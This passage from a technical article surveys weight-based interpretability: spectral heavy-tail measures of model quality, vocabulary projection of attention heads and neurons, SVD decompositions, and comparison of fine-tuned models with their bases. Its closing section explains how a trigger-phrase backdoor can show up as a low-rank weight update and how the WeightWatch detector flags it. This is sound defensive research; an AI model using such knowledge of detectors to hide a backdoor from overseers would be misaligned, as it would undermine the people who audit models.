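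Both measures correlated strongly with reported error within a series of similar image-recognition models. For 19 ResNet models, weighted alpha accounted for 89% of the variation in reported error (R² = 0.89), compared with 74% for the logarithm of the spectral norm. In three smaller series of four to six models each, both measures accounted for at least 90%, and the spectral-norm measure did slightly better in two of them. Such small series are weak evidence, especially because the more accurate models in a series also tend to be deeper.

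These results are for weighted alpha. Martin and colleagues recommend the plain average of α for telling good models from bad ones, but say it does less well at ranking good models. Their main example compares GPT with GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers but was trained on more and better text. α reaches 12 in GPT's later layers but never exceeds 6 in GPT-2 small. Weighted alpha should be lower for the better model, but it was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT-2 small, because many of GPT's matrices had abnormally small norms. Among the three larger GPT-2 models, weighted alpha fell as size increased, from 9.74 to 7.67 to 7.17, while the average α barely changed (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81). An analyst therefore has to know whether the models are all reasonably good before choosing a measure.

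The study also summarizes results for 108 models from a broader collection of more than 400. The summary includes only designs with at least five models, and only cases where the measure correlated positively with test error. Because it excludes cases where the correlation had the wrong sign, its averages can't be used to estimate how often the method fails.

### A trend that reverses within groups

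A trend across a collection can be the opposite of the trend within each group, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. For example, two shallow networks might have α of 3 and 4 and accuracies of 80% and 78%, while two deep ones have α of 5 and 6 and accuracies of 90% and 88%. At each depth, the network with the lower α is more accurate. But across all four, higher α goes with higher accuracy, because the deep networks have both.

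In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found this pattern in about 150 networks from a competition to predict how well networks perform on new data. The collection suited the question because it included both good and poor networks, in groups of equal depth. Within a group, the networks differed mainly in training settings such as batch size, weight decay and dropout (switching off random neurons during training).

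The table shows the results for the 54 networks trained on photographs of house numbers. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they put every pair of networks in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Group | α and test accuracy | Log spectral norm and test accuracy | Weighted alpha and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
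| 7 layers | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| 10 layers, first group | −0.87 | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| 10 layers, second group | −0.67 | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| 13 layers | −0.74 | 0.01 | −0.75 |

In each of the four groups, networks with lower α were more accurate, as heavy-tailed self-regularization implies. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, accuracy instead rose with α. The spectral norm's relationship with accuracy also reversed, with smaller norms going with higher accuracy, as classical learning theory suggests, only in the pooled data.

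Martin and Mahoney conclude that α tracks changes in training settings at a fixed depth, whereas norms track large changes in design. Weighted alpha combines the two, and the reversal disappeared when it was used in one half of the contest. They suggest that this combination is why weighted alpha did well in the *Nature Communications* study. In the other half of the contest, which included 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10's small images, weighted alpha had almost no relationship with accuracy within groups. Its τ averaged 0.11, compared with −0.41 for plain α.

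Because of the paradox, α may help to choose between two training runs of the same design, but a lower α in one of two different designs could reflect depth rather than quality. *AlphaQ* (2026), which uses α to decide how coarsely to round different parts of a model, reports that later work found that scale measures track the gap between training and test performance, while shape measures track quality itself. Matrix shape can also bias α, and parameter count may predict quality just as well, so comparisons between models of very different sizes need care.

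### The free-energy account

For years the theory had little statistical explanation for why heavy tails should be associated with model quality. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, offer one in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026).

This approach divides a network into its final weight matrix W and everything before it, which turns an input into a list of features. If the features are good, many different final matrices would give roughly the right answers. To measure this, the approach averages the probability of the correct training answers over final weights drawn at random from a bell curve. The Bayes free energy is minus the logarithm of that average, so lower is better.

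Computing it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues remove the data by assuming that the network fits its training examples exactly, and that W is the smallest matrix that does so. W then contains all the relevant information about how the features relate to the answers. Apart from terms that are the same for every model trained on the same data, the free energy per output becomes

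F = (λ/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) ln det(WᵀW) + ½ ln(2π/λ)

Here m is the number of outputs, Tr(WᵀW) is the sum of the eigenvalues, and det(WᵀW) is their product. λ sets how narrow the bell curve is and is not an eigenvalue. If we choose the λ that minimizes F, F becomes a constant plus ½ ln(A/G), where A is the ordinary average of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean.

For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, A is 3.75 and G is about 2.83, so the variable part is 0.14. Multiplying all four eigenvalues by 100 doesn't change this value, so with this λ the free energy measures the shape of the spectrum. Four equal eigenvalues would give 0, the best possible value, while 1, 1, 1 and 12, which have the same sum as 1, 2, 4 and 8, would give 0.35. A more lopsided spectrum therefore has a worse free energy, which seems to contradict the idea that heavy tails are good.

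Wilson and colleagues describe trained spectra with a family of curves that has two parameters, κ and β. For a fixed κ, the free energy has a single minimum as the ratio h = κ/β varies, so a spectrum's tail can be too heavy as well as too light. With h at its best value, raising κ lowers the free energy further and brings the curve closer to the Marchenko-Pastur law of random matrices. A trained network can't reach that law, because truly random weights can't fit a complex training set. On this account, the best spectrum departs from randomness only as far as fitting the data requires. This explains why trained networks have heavy tails, but it doesn't support the rule that a heavier tail means a better model.

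Wilson and colleagues also followed networks during training. For the image network ResNet50, test error was lowest when h reached its predicted best value. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they set λ to one divided by the average eigenvalue at the epoch (pass through the training data) with the lowest test error. When the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the average eigenvalue is h/2γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's columns to its rows, and the predicted best h is 2γ/λ. The actual and predicted best values of h are therefore equal at that epoch, whatever the network has learned. When they instead computed λ separately at each epoch, which needs no test data, the correlation for image networks was very poor. Both choices of λ worked for the Pythia language models.

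Comparisons between finished models don't have this problem, because λ comes from each model's own weights. In these comparisons, the rank correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.71 for image models from the public torchvision library, −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, a correlation at least as strong as Qwen's, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten. The derivation also assumes that a model fits its training data exactly, which large language models usually don't.

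The same paper contains some of the strongest evidence against the older measures. It reports the following rank correlations between each measure and image-recognition accuracy. All five measures should be lower for better models, so a useful measure would have a strongly negative value in every column.

| Measure | Weights used in the 2021 study | Current weights | Models with dropout before the last layer | Vision transformers |
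|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 0.48 | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Frobenius norm | −0.88 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.17 |
| Spectral norm | −0.89 | 0.35 | −0.66 | −0.31 |
| Weighted alpha | −0.87 | 0.53 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| α | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.08 | 0.77 |

The most important comparison is between the first two columns. Wilson and colleagues reproduced the strong results of the *Nature Communications* study on the original files. They then repeated the test on the weights that torchvision distributed in May 2026, leaving out vision transformers and models with dropout before the last layer. This time, the correlations for the norms and weighted alpha had the wrong sign. The second column covers more designs, but that doesn't fully explain the change, because the correlation for weighted alpha weakened from a perfect −1.00 to −0.20 among ResNets alone. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the newer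 weights, which developers have tuned heavily for accuracy, may be over-regularized. Because the correlation depends on which release of the same models an analyst downloads, it is a poor basis for judging an unfamiliar model.

### Changing alpha without changing quality

Correlations can't show whether a good α is necessary or sufficient for a good model. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested both by altering trained networks. They trained 100 small networks to recognize handwritten digits. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, and each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8, well within the healthy range. They then reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. For three of the middle layers, this lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, yet it often moved the layer's α far above 6. Replacing a layer with new random numbers lowered accuracy by about 87 points,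 to roughly chance level, but the resulting α values covered much the same range as after the resets. In some of these networks, the replaced layer still had an α of around 5.

Larger models gave similar results. In GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large, replacing a single layer with random weights often made little difference to performance, and the rank correlations between the new layer's α and performance were only −0.04 and −0.13.

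These resets aren't strictly function-preserving, although in the mildest case about 97% of the network's predictions stayed the same. α might also still track quality among networks that people actually train, since no normal training run produces a network with one layer reset. In another experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this more directly. They fixed the singular values in advance and trained only the directions, with α held between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20. All three sets of networks reached similar accuracy, around 90%, so a healthy α was not necessary for learning this task. The test is limited because handwritten digits are easy to classify and fixing the singular values lowered every network's accuracy by several points compared with normal training.

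They offer another explanation for why good models usually have α between 2 and 6. In their small networks, α after training depended strongly on α before training. Developers use similar methods to set the initial weights, which may partly explain why many finished models end up in the same range.

It is also unclear whether the tails follow a power law. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared power-law fits with fits of a log-normal distribution, which can look similar over a limited range. Of 49 matrices in GPT-2, the power law fit clearly better for none, the log-normal fit better for 3, and the comparison was inconclusive for 46. In GPT-2 Large, it was inconclusive for all 145. An exponent can still be a useful summary of how fast a tail falls, but these fits don't support treating 2 as a value with special physical meaning.

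Training settings can also shift α. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models with about 0.6 billion parameters on the same data, changing only how the learning rate (the size of each update) fell over time. After training, 79% of one model's matrices had α between 2 and 6, compared with 61% of the other's. Someone who saw only these percentages might wrongly conclude that the second model was trained on worse data.

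*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports a case in which the model with the better-looking α trained worse. The paper compares standard language models with a variant that replaces the normalisation step with a function that limits large activations. In a model with 64 million parameters trained on 118 million tokens, the average α was 4.18 for the standard version and 2.76 for the variant. The variant's lower α would usually suggest a better-trained model, but the variant learned less well when data was plentiful.

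### Quality without content

Even where α correlates with quality, it doesn't indicate what a model has learned to do, because singular values leave out the directions. Zhang and colleagues found that a spectrum can carry traces of a model's family, but two models with the same spectra could have entirely different skills.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found that most of the learning in their digit networks was in the directions. The networks reached good accuracy when training could adjust only the directions, with every singular value fixed at 1. They did worse when training could adjust only the singular values.

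An experiment by Wilson and colleagues shows that a heavy tail reveals little about what a network has learned. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, so a picture with the label "frog" was no more likely to show a frog than a truck. The network could memorize the labels, but it couldn't learn anything that would help it classify new pictures. Their family of heavy-tailed curves still fitted its weights very well.

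## Reading what attention heads and neurons do from their weights

A matrix's directions determine what it acts on, and its singular values show how strongly. A direction in the residual stream is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a reader can't interpret directly. Researchers can translate this list into words using the embedding matrix W_E or the unembedding matrix W_U, because both link vectors to tokens. This method is called vocabulary projection.

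### From a head's weights to a table of tokens

Multiplying a head's value-output matrix W_VO by the two vocabulary matrices gives

M = W_E W_VO W_U

which has one row and one column per token. The entry in row s and column t is the amount the head would add to the score of t as the next token if it attended only to s. This assumes that the residual stream at s still holds the token's original embedding, and that no later layer alters what the head adds.

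An example model has three tokens, "hot", "cold" and "the", and a residual stream of two numbers. The rows of W_E are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and W_U is the transpose of W_E. Head A's W_VO has rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), so it triples every vector. Head B's W_VO has rows (0, 3) and (3, 0), so it triples every vector and swaps its two numbers.

| Attended token | Head A adds to hot, cold, the | Head B adds to hot, cold, the |
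|---|---|---|
| hot | 3, 0, −3 | 0, 3, −3 |
| cold | 0, 3, −3 | 3, 0, −3 |
| the | −3, −3, 6 | −3, −3, 6 |

Head A is a copying head. The largest entry in each row is on the diagonal, so attending to a token raises that token's own score the most. Head B produces antonyms for two of the three tokens, turning "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot".

The query-key matrix gives a second table, W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ. Each row corresponds to a current token, each column corresponds to an earlier token, and each entry is the attention score between them. If W_QK has the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), the row for "hot" is 0, 2, −2, so at "hot" the head attends most to an earlier "cold". Scores can only be compared within a row, because softmax depends on the differences between them, and adding 10 to a whole row leaves the attention weights unchanged. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly correct way to put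 the rows on a common scale.

The query-key table works best for first-layer heads because their inputs are still close to the embeddings. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), Kamoda and colleagues used the first-layer query-key matrices of GPT-2 small to explain, without running the model, how it joins the pieces of split words.

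In a model with one attention layer and no MLP, the two tables for each head and the product W_E W_U describe nearly all of the computation, apart from position and normalisation. Elhage and colleagues used such tables to find a systematic error. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because one table links "keep" with "in" and "at", the other links "keep" with "mind" and "bay", and neither links all three words of a phrase.

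### Counting copying heads

A real table has billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number to detect copying, using eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens that M multiplies by a constant, and the eigenvalue is that constant. If the eigenvalue is positive, the combination of tokens raises its own scores.

The eigenvalues are 9, 3 and 0 for head A, and 9, −3 and 0 for head B. Both heads triple the combination "hot minus cold", but head B also reverses its sign, so its second eigenvalue is −3 instead of 3. An analyst can find the non-zero eigenvalues without building the full table, W_E W_V W_O W_U, because they are the same as those of W_O W_U W_E W_V, which has only 64 rows and columns for a head of width 64.

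A head with random weights has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of 10 of the 12 heads were strongly skewed toward positive values, and the largest table entries also suggested copying. They regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof. For example, a two-token table with rows (−1, 2) and (−4, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet the first token lowers its own score. In somewhat larger models, they also saw heads that copy a word's gender, number or tense instead of the word itself, which makes copying harder to define.

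### What a neuron reads and writes

The same projection works for an MLP neuron's input and output weights. Multiplying W_E by the neuron's column of W_in shows how strongly each token's embedding would activate the neuron, and multiplying its row of W_out by W_U shows which tokens it promotes. In the three-token model, a ReLU neuron with input weights (1, 0) and output weights (0, 2) responds to "hot" by adding 0 to the score of "hot", 2 to "cold" and −2 to "the".

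Most recent models have gated neurons, which are harder to read. Such a neuron multiplies g(x · w_gate) by x · w_in, and the second factor can be negative. When it is, the neuron subtracts its output weights from the residual stream and suppresses the words that its output list seems to promote. The list's sign is also arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out does not change the model's function.

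Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, avoid this problem by computing the cosine between the direction a neuron reads (w_in) and the direction it writes (w_out). The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Reversing the signs of both vectors doesn't change it. A neuron with a cosine above 0.5 is an enrichment neuron, which typically strengthens a direction already present, and one with a cosine below −0.5 is a depletion neuron, which typically weakens it. If the gate weights point in an unrelated direction, the effect depends on something else being present. For example, a neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only when a verb is likely to come next.

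In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the median cosine was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. They suggest that enrichment neurons help the model recall facts about a topic. The weights alone can't confirm this, partly because both types of neuron have the opposite effect when the gate's input is slightly negative, which makes g slightly negative too.

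### Scoring heads for known relations

Many heads do something other than copying. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, by Amit Elhelo and Mor Geva, introduces MAPS, a method that searches the tables for other operations. The analyst lists pairs of tokens that share a relation, such as France and Paris or Egypt and Cairo for "country to capital". A head's score is the share of pairs (s, t) for which t's entry is among the k largest in row s of M. With k = 1 and the pairs hot–cold and cold–hot, head B scores 1 and head A scores 0. To find heads that suppress a relation, MAPS uses the smallest entries instead.

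Elhelo and Geva scored every attention head in six models: GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. They scored each head on 20 relations involving factual knowledge, grammar, translation and simple operations such as finding a word's first letter. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold they chose after looking at heads with random weights.

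They first compared these scores with what the heads do in a running model. They used prompts such as "This is a document about England", projected each head's output into the vocabulary, and computed the same score from that. When they forced the heads in Llama-3.1 8B to attend only to the last token, the two scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations. Both scores use the same W_VO and W_U, so this version mainly tests whether a token's embedding is a good substitute for what the head receives at its layer.

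Letting the heads attend normally is a harder test. The correlation stayed at 0.85 for mapping countries to capitals and 0.95 for copying names, but fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for mapping words to their last letters. It was below 0.5 in both versions of the test for linking works to locations and companies to products.

In the second check, Elhelo and Geva removed heads from the running model. For each relation, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero (up to 150 heads in Pythia 12B) and compared the effect with removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads. They also measured accuracy on unrelated tasks. The table gives some of the results for Pythia 12B.

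| Relation | Intact model | Without relation heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |

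The result for capitals is convincing because the model lost this ability completely but did as well as before on the other tasks. The heads for comparatives are less specific, since removing them also damaged unrelated tasks. In the Llama-3.1 models the drops were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded the drops for both comparisons.

MAPS also rediscovered heads that earlier researchers had identified by running GPT-2 small and medium, and found 25 more in the small model and 46 more in the medium one that seemed to do similar things. Although the tables have rows only for single tokens, the scores also correlate with the heads' outputs for names made of several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, this correlation was at most 0.05 lower than for single tokens.

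To find operations that nobody thought to include in the list of relations, MAPS takes the 30 tokens whose embeddings W_VO stretches the most and collects the five highest entries in each token's row. GPT-4o then looks for a pattern in these entries. It reported one for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. Some were unexpected, such as a head that turns "day" into "month" and "month" into "year". Human judgments of whether a pattern was present matched GPT-4o's in 80% of cases.

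### Splitting a head into directions

A head often does several things. Among the heads that MAPS could classify, 38% in GPT-2 XL and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B implemented relations from more than one category. SVD offers a way to separate them, because each pair of directions in W_VO links something the head reads to something it writes. SVD of W_QK likewise splits the attention score between a current vector x and an earlier vector y into separate contributions:

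x W_QK yᵀ = Σ λ_i (x · q_i)(y · k_i)

Here q_i and k_i are the paired directions and λ_i is their singular value. A pair adds a lot to the score only if x lines up with q_i and y lines up with k_i.

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this to the 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. In layer 11, head 25, one pair links festival-related words such as "pumpkin" with seasonal words such as "Halloween", and another involves place names. These descriptions came from a language model that summarized the texts that activate each direction, so the method uses activations as well as weights.

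Cho and colleagues scored each description by how well it predicted which texts activate the direction. Many descriptions scored above 0.9, compared with 0.143 for random guessing. The researchers warn that these scores don't show that the directions matter, because the same procedure produces plausible descriptions for random directions. Deleting a pair of directions is a better test. When they set the singular value of the Halloween pair to zero, attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" weakened. Their formula leaves out Llama's rotary position encoding, so it is exact only for two vectors at the same position.

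SVD also doesn't give unique directions when two singular values are equal. Head A's W_VO has the singular values 3 and 3, so SVD could return (1, 0) and (0, 1) or, just as validly, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Projecting the first direction of each pair into the vocabulary gives "hot" for the first pair and mostly "cold" for the second. When the singular values are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can mix the directions in the same way. SVD directions must also be perpendicular, although the concepts a model uses need not be. Parameter decomposition drops this requirement and uses data to learn the split.

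Reading only a weight matrix's strongest directions, those with the largest singular values, may also miss some effects of training. *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest singular values in pretrained transformers differ clearly from those of random matrices, which suggests that training has shaped them too.

### Directions in an image model

An image model has no text tokens to translate its directions into. CLIP's directions can still be described in words, because its training places pictures and captions in one shared space. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SITH, which applies SVD to the value-output matrices of CLIP's image encoder. It then describes each direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday terms. SITH needs no images and doesn't run the image encoder, but it does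 run CLIP's text encoder to get a vector for each concept.

Choosing the concepts most similar to a direction can miss part of its meaning. Suppose a direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0), "red" is (1, 0, 0), "crimson" is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and "apple" is (0, 1, 0). The similarities are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.6, so the top two concepts are "red" and "crimson", and "apple" is left out. SITH's algorithm, COMP, also starts with "red", but then subtracts the part that "red" explains. This leaves (0, 0.6, 0), which matches "apple" but not "crimson", so COMP describes the direction as 0.8 "red" plus 0.6 "apple".

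COMP also rewards concepts that resemble those already chosen:

score of a concept = its match with the remainder + λ × its average similarity to the chosen concepts

With λ = 0.3, "apple" scores 0.6 and "crimson" scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If λ were above 0.75, COMP would choose "crimson" instead. A higher λ therefore gives tidier but less complete explanations.

Gentile and colleagues tested SITH on the last four of the 24 layers of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. SITH matched the strongest direction in one head to the concepts "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and a direction in another head to "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos". A language model, GPT-5-mini, rated how coherent each set of concepts was. COMP selects for coherence, so good ratings are partly to be expected.

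Two other checks are more independent. When Gentile and colleagues replaced the last layer's directions with sums of concepts, the model's image-classification accuracy hardly changed. They also searched about 12 million images for those that best matched each direction, and a vision-language model generally rated these images as fitting the descriptions.

Gentile and colleagues also edited the model. Waterbirds is a test in which many birds appear against the wrong background, such as a land bird in front of water. GPT-5-mini identified the directions whose concepts described backgrounds, and the researchers set the singular values of those directions to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% for the hardest combination of bird and background. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered both figures slightly. An earlier method that removes whole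 heads, and needs images to choose them, reached 81.8% and 68.0%. Strengthening the relevant directions for flowers, aircraft and textures raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

### MLP layers that can be decomposed exactly

The function g prevents an analyst from multiplying an MLP's matrices together. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) study a layer that omits it. Such a bilinear layer computes

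((x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_in)) W_out

Each neuron now multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, so every output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. These weights form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, with one number for each output and pair of inputs. For any chosen output direction, the tensor reduces to a symmetric matrix Q, and the layer's output in that direction is

x Q xᵀ = Σ λ_i (x · v_i)²

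where v_i are the eigenvectors of Q and λ_i its eigenvalues. This is exact for every input.

For example, a neuron with gate weights (1, 0), input weights (0, 1) and output weight 1 multiplies its two inputs. Its matrix Q has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), with eigenvalues ½ and −½ along the sum and the difference of the inputs. For the input (3, 5), the two terms are (3 + 5)²/4 = 16 and −(3 − 5)²/4 = −1, which sum to 15. If either input is zero, the terms cancel. A neuron that responds only when both inputs are nonzero therefore typically has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of similar size.

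Pearce and colleagues trained small bilinear networks on handwritten digits. Only a few eigenvalues per digit were large, and their eigenvectors looked like pen strokes when translated into pixels. Keeping only a handful of the eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. They also used the eigenvectors alone to build patterns that made the network misread digits when added to an image. These patterns caused more errors than shuffled versions of them did.

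In another test, a network had to recognize images that resembled a hidden target picture or its negative. The eigenvector for the network's one large eigenvalue showed the target. Earlier researchers had needed the dataset and a hint to solve this puzzle, but they worked on the puzzle's original network, and the bilinear method doesn't apply to that network.

Language models take more preparation, because the analyst must first choose output directions. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders, which learn from activations, so this part of the work does not rely on weights alone. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they studied what they call the "not-good" feature, which responds to negation and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, the pattern of a component that needs both inputs, here a negation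 and an earlier feature that promotes negative words. The two eigenvectors predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 counting only inputs where the feature was active. They say they hand-picked this case, but across three language models, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most features, again counting only inputs where the feature was active.

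Bilinear layers perform almost as well as the gated MLPs in current models. Pearce and colleagues found that they reach the same loss in the same training time, and a slightly higher loss on the same amount of data. But a developer has to choose bilinear layers before training. The MLPs in Llama, Gemma and Qwen include the function g, so they can't be decomposed this way.

### Where the reading breaks down

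For ordinary MLPs, an analyst can read each neuron's input and output weights but can't multiply the layer's weight matrices together to get its overall effect. Elhage and colleagues estimate that MLPs contain two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also exchange information with MLPs, so methods that cover only attention can explain less than a third of the weights.

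Normalisation causes a milder problem. Before a head reads a vector, the model divides it by its size, which multiplies a whole row of the token table by one number. In the three-token model, RMSNorm turns head A's row for "hot" from 3, 0, −3 into about 4.2, 0, −4.2 and leaves the row for "the" unchanged. The order within each row stays the same, so this scaling can't change a MAPS score. But it affects comparisons of strength between rows, and in deeper layers the size depends on everything earlier layers have added. The learned gains can also change the order within a row, unless the analyst folds them into the matrices first.

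Vocabulary projection also assumes that a layer represents information in the same way as the final output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this assumption the technique's main limitation. In the MAPS study, GPT-4o found a pattern in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. A head without a readable pattern may still be important, since it may prepare information that only later layers use. Heads that work with positions or whole idioms don't show up in pairs of tokens either. A partial remedy, which Elhelo and Geva credit to Gould and colleagues, is to pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP before building the table.

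The most serious problem is that many operations need several layers. An induction head, for example, continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the head attends from the second "Mrs" back to "Dursley" and copies it. An earlier head makes this possible by writing at each position which token came before, so the position of "Dursley" also carries the information "Mrs". The induction head's own query-key table doesn't show this. The relevant table includes the earlier head's value-output matrix:

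W_E W_QK (W_VO of the earlier head)ᵀ W_Eᵀ

In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that the induction heads' tables for this path had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, as expected if the heads work by matching tokens.

They found the earlier head by measuring the size of the product W_QK (W_VO)ᵀ relative to its two factors and comparing the result with the value for random matrices. In their small model, only one first-layer head stood out. Searching a larger model is much harder. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs in different layers and 380,160 chains of three. Some large products are also misleading because the model never uses the connection between those heads.

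### Results that carry over to other models

A singular vector is a list of coordinates in one model's residual stream, so comparing it directly with a vector from a separately trained model is meaningless. Comparing heads by labels such as "layer 11, head 25" is meaningless for such models too. These results can carry over only to a fine-tuned version of the model or another close relative. Even within a single model, Llama 3.2-1B, Cho and colleagues found only a slight correlation between the closeness of two heads' main query and key directions and the similarity of their attention patterns.

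Results are easier to compare between models when they are expressed in terms the models share. Token tables can be compared between models with the same tokenizer, and SITH's descriptions can be compared between CLIP models if the concept list is the same. For Pearce and colleagues' digit networks, the shared terms are pixels. The leading eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so the runs had learned nearly the same patterns.

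Summary numbers such as relation scores, eigenvalue signs and neuron cosines have the same definition for models of any width. Elhelo and Geva found that the highest score for a given relation was similar in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and Llama-3.1 70B. To adjust for vocabulary size, they generally used k = 25 for Llama's roughly 130,000 tokens and k = 10 for the others' 50,000, about 0.02% of the vocabulary in each case. But a model with more heads has more chances of a high score by luck, and Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, more than four times as many as GPT-2 XL. The word pairs also differ slightly between models because their tokenizers keep different words as single tokens.

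## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A fine-tuned model and its base are the easiest pair to compare, because their neurons still correspond and an analyst can subtract one file's weights from the other's. The weights are usually very similar. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared seven public pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the weights in every pair.

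### One update, one pair of directions

The weight difference of a matrix is ΔW = W_tuned − W_base. For the same input x, the fine-tuned matrix outputs x W_base + x ΔW, so ΔW contains every change that fine-tuning made to the matrix. The rank of ΔW is its number of non-zero singular values, each of which pairs one input direction with one output direction.

Suppose W_base is the matrix from the earlier SVD example, with rows (6, 4) and (8, −3), and fine-tuning changes the rows to (6, 7) and (8, 1). ΔW then has rows (0, 3) and (0, 4). It has rank one because it is the product of the column (0.6, 0.8) and the row (0, 5). For the input (0.6, 0.8), the base matrix outputs (10, 0) and the fine-tuned one outputs (10, 5). For the perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6), both output (0, 5). The fine-tuned matrix adds a multiple of (0, 5) to the base output, in proportion to the input's component along (0.6,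 0.8). A backdoor could work this way if the input direction represented the trigger phrase and the added output made the model more likely to comply.

Zhong and Raghunathan give a reason to expect such simple differences. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes a matrix by the product of a column (the input) and a row (a correction to the output). If the input is the same at every step, the column never changes, so the total difference has rank one no matter how long training lasts. In practice, a matrix receives many different inputs, but a trigger phrase repeated in many training examples could have a similar effect.

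LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the rank of ΔW small by freezing W_base and training only two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that ΔW = BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. People often share the two thin matrices as a small file called an adapter. An analyst who has the adapter already has the weight difference and doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's.

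When training can change every weight, the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Altaf fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples. About 97% of the singular values of the weight difference were at least 1% of the largest, compared with 99.6% for random matrices, so by this measure the change looks almost random. But the strongest direction accounted for 4.2% of the sum of squared singular values, compared with 0.6% for random matrices. Methods that keep only the top directions therefore capture the least random part of the change but leave out most of it.

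A concentrated difference doesn't show that the model learned anything useful. Altaf also trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, then repeated the training with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first version preferred the better answer in 65% of new pairs and the second in 51% (chance level), yet the two weight differences had the same size and nearly the same spectrum. Training on text with scrambled word order produced the most concentrated difference of all.

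### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, starts from the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, W_O and W_out. The analyst subtracts the base model's version of each matrix from the fine-tuned model's, applies SVD to the difference, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions for each matrix, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. This stage requires no data and no forward pass.

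The directions alone don't show which inputs are unusual, so the second stage runs the model. For each token in a stream of ordinary conversations, WeightWatch computes the cosine between the residual stream and every direction, and it records the lowest and highest values for each direction. It flags a new input if any token's cosine falls outside the recorded range, then widens the range to include it. In one backdoored model, the 12th strongest direction in a single layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful.

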